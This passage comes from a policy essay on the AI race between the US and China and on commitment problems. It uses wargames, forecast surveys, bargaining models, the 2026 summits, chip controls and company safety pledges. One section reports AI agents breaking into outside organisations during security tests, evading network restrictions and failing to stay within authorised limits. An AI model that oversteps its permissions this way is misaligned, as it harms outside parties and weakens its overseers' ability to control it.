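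RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reports having run hundreds of simulations, but far fewer of each scenario. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 games, about five per scenario. For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants in total. People in the same room influence one another, so the sample size for estimating how often groups reach a certain decision is closer to ten than to 119.

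The absence of an attack in so few games is only weak evidence that attacks are unlikely. If players had a 30 percent chance of launching a preventive attack in each run, six runs would still pass without one about 12 percent of the time. Even in 43 games, an event with a 5 percent chance per game would never occur about 11 percent of the time. A nuclear war could be the outcome that matters most even if it were that unlikely.

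Running a wargame more times wouldn't fix a scenario that exaggerates the shift in power. If the organisers tell players that AGI will bring control of the world, the players' choices show what people might do if they believed that, but not whether governments will believe it. Players also know that nobody will die if they are wrong, which could make them reckless, or more willing than a real government to trust a rival's promise.

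Real officials sometimes take part in wargames. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* that members of the US House of Representatives considered how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, hosted the exercise. Legislators are closer to power than most players, but they were considering how to answer an attack, which is a different decision from whether to strike first. In a real crisis, the president would also make most of the urgent decisions.

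Researchers could run many more wargames by using AI systems as players. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players represent two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute, and they argue that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. Until the cause is known, researchers may learn more about the models and their instructions than about governments, even from a thousand automated games.

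Rich Girven describes the purpose of RAND's exercises as preparedness rather than prediction. Such exercises are useful for revealing misunderstandings that a formal model would leave out. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

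Restraint in AI could be just as easy to misread. If American companies stopped releasing their most capable models, Washington might see this as caution, while Beijing might conclude that the companies were keeping the models for military use. A single simulation can show that such a misunderstanding is possible between real Americans and Chinese, but not how often it would happen.

### How far apart the forecasts are

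Surveys reach many more people than wargames and can include questions about the shift itself. The research group AI Impacts regularly surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. In 2022, it asked them what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate was a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, within two years of that point, and an 80 percent chance within thirty years. The median estimate of the chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions was 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty.

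Most of these researchers therefore expected a large change after human-level AI, but probably not a sudden one. A government relying on their estimates would plan mainly for a slow power shift, while allowing for a substantial chance of a fast one.

The date of human-level AI is even less certain. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. But the 50 percent date for machines being able to do every human occupation was 2116. The two milestones are so similar that the 69-year gap probably reflects the wording of the questions more than a difference between tasks and occupations. The answers are also three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

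People who specialise in forecasting AI can be far more confident of early dates. In the spring of 2026, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was mid-2028. Part of the difference arises because an automated coder is a much less demanding milestone than AI that outperforms humans at everything. But people also disagree when they answer the same question, as the experts and superforecasters did in METR's exercise on the growth of effective compute.

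Whether such a disagreement matters depends on what a state can do about the danger. Suppose a rapid acceleration would raise a rival's chance of winning a war by 40 percentage points, and that without one the rival's chance would stay the same. A government that accepts the experts' median forecast of 20 percent expects an average rise of 8 points, and one that accepts the superforecasters' 8 percent expects 3.2. Neither would start a war that destroyed a fifth of what was at stake, because the expected rise would have to exceed 25 points to justify it, which requires a probability of acceleration above about 62 percent.

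An attack that destroyed only 5 percent and permanently ended the rival's programme would be worthwhile above about 5.3 points, so the first government would launch it and the second would not. Ordinary differences between forecasts are therefore more likely to affect the decision to sabotage than the decision to go to war. The threshold for sabotage is higher if it only delays the rival.

### What disagreement does to the price of restraint

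Differences in expected timing can also prevent states from reaching an agreement at all. Suppose a rising state could gain an advantage worth 100 units by racing, its rival would lose the same amount, and the rival offers to pay it to hold back. With a discount factor of 0.96 a year, a rising state that expects the advantage in two years would want at least 92 units today, but a rival that expects it in twenty would pay at most 44.

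If the rising state expects its advantage in two years and the declining state expects it in twenty, the rising state wants at least 92 units and the declining state will pay at most 44. They can't agree, even though both are honest and would keep their word. If the expectations are reversed, any payment between 44 and 92 would satisfy both. Disagreement about timing therefore blocks a deal when the rising state expects its advantage sooner than its rival does, and makes one easier when the rival expects it sooner. This example leaves out the risks of racing, which would lower the minimum payment the rising state would accept.

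The states could try to avoid the dispute over the date by making the payment due only when AI reaches an agreed capability threshold. But by then the rising state would already have held back, and the declining state might refuse to pay.

### Public support for a preventive attack

Leaders of democracies may also consider whether voters would support an attack. Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, asked people in Britain and the United States whether they would support a strike on a country that was about to build its first nuclear weapon. They randomly varied the description of the country. In both places, support was more than ten percentage points lower when the country was a democracy than when it was an autocracy. Respondents saw democracies as less threatening and had stronger moral objections to attacking them.

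This survey result is better evidence of cause than the patterns in wargames, because each person read a randomly assigned description. If the result carries over to AI, the American public would tolerate an attack on a Chinese project more readily than one on a British project at the same stage. But a data centre that also serves hospitals and businesses may look less threatening than a nuclear bomb. Low public support would also restrain a covert cyberattack much less than an open strike, because a government could carry out the cyberattack without asking the public.

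### What American and Chinese leaders expect

The evidence on what leaders believe is mostly indirect. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* claims that winner-takes-all thinking has taken hold in Washington among policymakers and most think tanks. This is an essayist's judgment of a large and divided group, and people who work on AI policy may talk about decisive advantages more than the officials who would order an attack.

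China's leaders may see the contest differently. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to put AI to use. IAPS similarly observes that influential people in China are more doubtful that larger language models will lead to superintelligence. In the Two Moonshots scenario, by contrast, China spends $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. American players who practise on that scenario could come to expect a Chinese race to AGI that Chan thinks is not happening. But Chan is an outside observer, and a government pursuing AGI would have good reason to hide it.

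If both descriptions are accurate, the two governments hold the combination of beliefs that makes restraint hardest to negotiate. The United States would expect a large advantage soon and demand large concessions for giving it up, while China would see little reason to make them. China would also see little reason to attack while it remained sceptical, but a striking demonstration of AI's power could end that scepticism within weeks. By then the United States might be close to the threshold, leaving China much less time to negotiate than if it had been worried from the start.

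## How governments and AI companies have acted in 2025 and 2026

Governments and AI companies had real advantages at stake in 2026, unlike wargame players, who lose nothing real by breaking a promise. American and Chinese leaders agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about accidents, but neither side accepted a limit on development. Some AI companies paused part of their work, and most of these pauses lasted a few weeks.

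Most of the promises made in 2026 are not good tests of the commitment problem, because keeping them would not require a state or company to give up any of its future power.

| Promise or proposal | Would it limit future power? | Does it depend on relative position? |
|---|---|---|
| American-Chinese channel for AI incidents | No | No |
| American-Chinese exchanges on testing | Hardly | No |
| Human control of major military decisions | Perhaps, if both sides kept to it | Not as reported |
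| Anthropic's pledge to delay dangerous development | Yes | Yes, Anthropic must believe it has a significant lead |
| Pauses after security incidents | For a few weeks | Not openly |
| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Hardly | No |
| Coordinated pacing of AI development | Yes | Yes, rivals must slow down too |

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first talks took place around the time of Xi's visit to Washington in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

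At the end of that visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name for the talks does not mean they concern systems far beyond human ability.

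An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it leaves both free to build whatever they like. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that later talks might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Both governments could cooperate against these dangers without giving up any advantage over each other.

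Bessent went a little further in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the US and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods carries little risk, but sharing results would be riskier because, in some race models, rivals take more risks when they learn they are nearly level.

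Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports Xi's statement that AI must always remain under human control but does not mention military decisions.

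Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons in human hands, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The promise Bessent described is much broader and harder to define. It could require a commander to approve every strike, or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

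This is the only item in the talks that might directly limit military power. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. If removing humans from the authorisation of strikes made an army faster, both sides would be tempted to do it in a war. A rival could hardly detect the change beforehand, because it would be made in software, which can't be seen from above as a data centre can.

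Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details or date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### Chips stayed outside the bargain

The United States kept trying to limit China's power while the two governments talked. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. The rules cover data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. Beijing objected and threatened countermeasures.

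In the bargaining models, renting out computing power looked like a relatively safe concession for the owner, but under the November rules a Chinese company that relied on rented chips could lose them within days. This gives China a strong reason to make its own chips, even if they are worse. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own supply.

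China has similar leverage over the United States through rare earths and other critical minerals. In early December, Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reported that the United States was accusing China of failing to ease rare earth supplies as promised. China had extended its suspension of some mineral export restrictions, but only until January. The two countries' October 2025 trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi were due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

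These short extensions resemble the step-by-step renegotiation in the bargaining models, because each side can withhold something the other needs if it dislikes the next terms. But the truce covers trade, and the two governments have not used the same leverage to enforce a limit on AI development.

### Anthropic's pledge and its condition

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the company would no longer delay dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to The Edge Singapore.

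GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem. If one careful developer slows down while the others continue, less careful developers may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

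The condition greatly reduces how often the pledge would apply. If every company adopted the same rule, at most one would have to pause at any time, and in a close race none would. Each company would also judge for itself whether its lead was significant. The leader could not pause for long without losing its lead, since a three-month pause would erase a three-month lead if rivals continued at the same pace.

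It is less clear that Anthropic broke a promise. Participants in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagree about whether the earlier kind of commitment ever meant pausing while everyone else carried on. If it did, Anthropic abandoned a demanding promise when its competitive position made it inconvenient. If not, Anthropic only stated a condition that had always applied. Either way, Anthropic had written the rule and could rewrite it, so a competitor had little reason to rely on it.

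### Pauses after the security incidents

Six months later, two companies did stop some work without waiting for their rivals. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra* (September 2026). After disclosing that its own models had breached three organisations during tests, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

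OpenAI paused again in September after another agent got around its network restrictions. This time it stopped other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported that it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, in which no company ever slows down alone. But the companies gave up little future power by pausing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eight weeks after announcing the September pause. A company whose agents have attacked outsiders also risks lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation if it carries on as before, so it might pause out of self-interest even if it didn't care about a wider catastrophe.

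### The call to slow down together

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving much faster than political institutions. His later *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

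That choice fits Anthropic's February policy. Evaluators might slow the company slightly, but it could admit them without falling far behind. It would have fallen much further behind if it had slowed its own progress and its rivals had refused to follow.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company also develops AI, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had on its own delayed a model over safety concerns. None of these responses included a limit on the speed of development.

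AI company employees also supported pacing in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its signatories don't control when their employers train new models, so the letter is better evidence of concern inside the companies than of what the companies would give up.

### Other explanations for the same conduct

American officials have cited fear of losing the lead more openly than any other explanation. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). A government that believed this would see even a small risk of Chinese cheating as a good reason to refuse limits.

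Each side has also described the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness. Bessent claimed in June that China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead, according to 凤凰网's *美财长大放厥词* (2026). Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Both accounts assume that a state enters talks because it is behind or fears falling behind, but they disagree about which state that is.

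The governments may instead have refused limits because they don't think the danger is great enough. VOA quotes Trump calling the technology "almost completely good", although he added that people had to watch it. A government that holds this view would reject a burdensome limit even if its rival were certain to comply, so better verification would not change its decision.

Domestic politics better explains Trump's change of tone. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, but by late November he was promising joint guardrails with Xi. In between, voters from both parties had opposed unrestricted data centre construction in the midterm elections, and growing technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. The balance of power between the US and China probably changed much less in those eight weeks. China had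 its own reason to be friendly. It wanted to stop further chip restrictions, as Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, pointed out in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both favoured selling American chips to China, according to KJZZ. Such sales are hard to explain if the whole government believes that losing the lead in AI would be fatal. But Trump argues that China will make the chips itself if the United States refuses to sell, and selling only older chips might preserve much of the American lead. An AI company that only wanted to keep earning money would have as much reason to cite its competitors as a reason not to slow down as one that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down.

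The pattern of promises is therefore consistent with a commitment problem, but it doesn't establish one. Governments would have many other reasons to sign agreements that require little of them and avoid ones that require a lot. A commitment problem also requires both sides to want the deal, and the announcements from the three summits don't show that either government wants to limit development at all. A better test would be to offer limits that each side could verify and enforce. Governments held back mainly by mistrust should be much more willing to accept such limits than governments that don't believe in the danger.

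### Companies can turn to a government

The companies come closer to meeting that requirement because several of their leaders say they would prefer a slower race. Legislation also offers them a possible solution that states lack. If Congress slowed every American developer equally, none would fall behind its domestic competitors by obeying, and regulators and courts could punish a company that cheated. Without such a law, companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might face legal action under competition law.

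The Trump administration has so far relied on a voluntary accord, which the leading companies signed in September. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The deadlines will make it easier to see whether the companies meet their commitments, but those commitments cover auditing and control of the models, not the pace of development.

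An American law could not bind Chinese developers, so a company worried about them would still have a reason to resist it. The United States and China have no shared legislature or court. They can punish each other by withholding chips or minerals, but doing so also hurts the country that withholds them, and each must decide for itself whether the other has cheated. A company that falls behind may lose its customers or go bankrupt, while a government may fear for its country's survival and has armed forces it can use before the gap grows.
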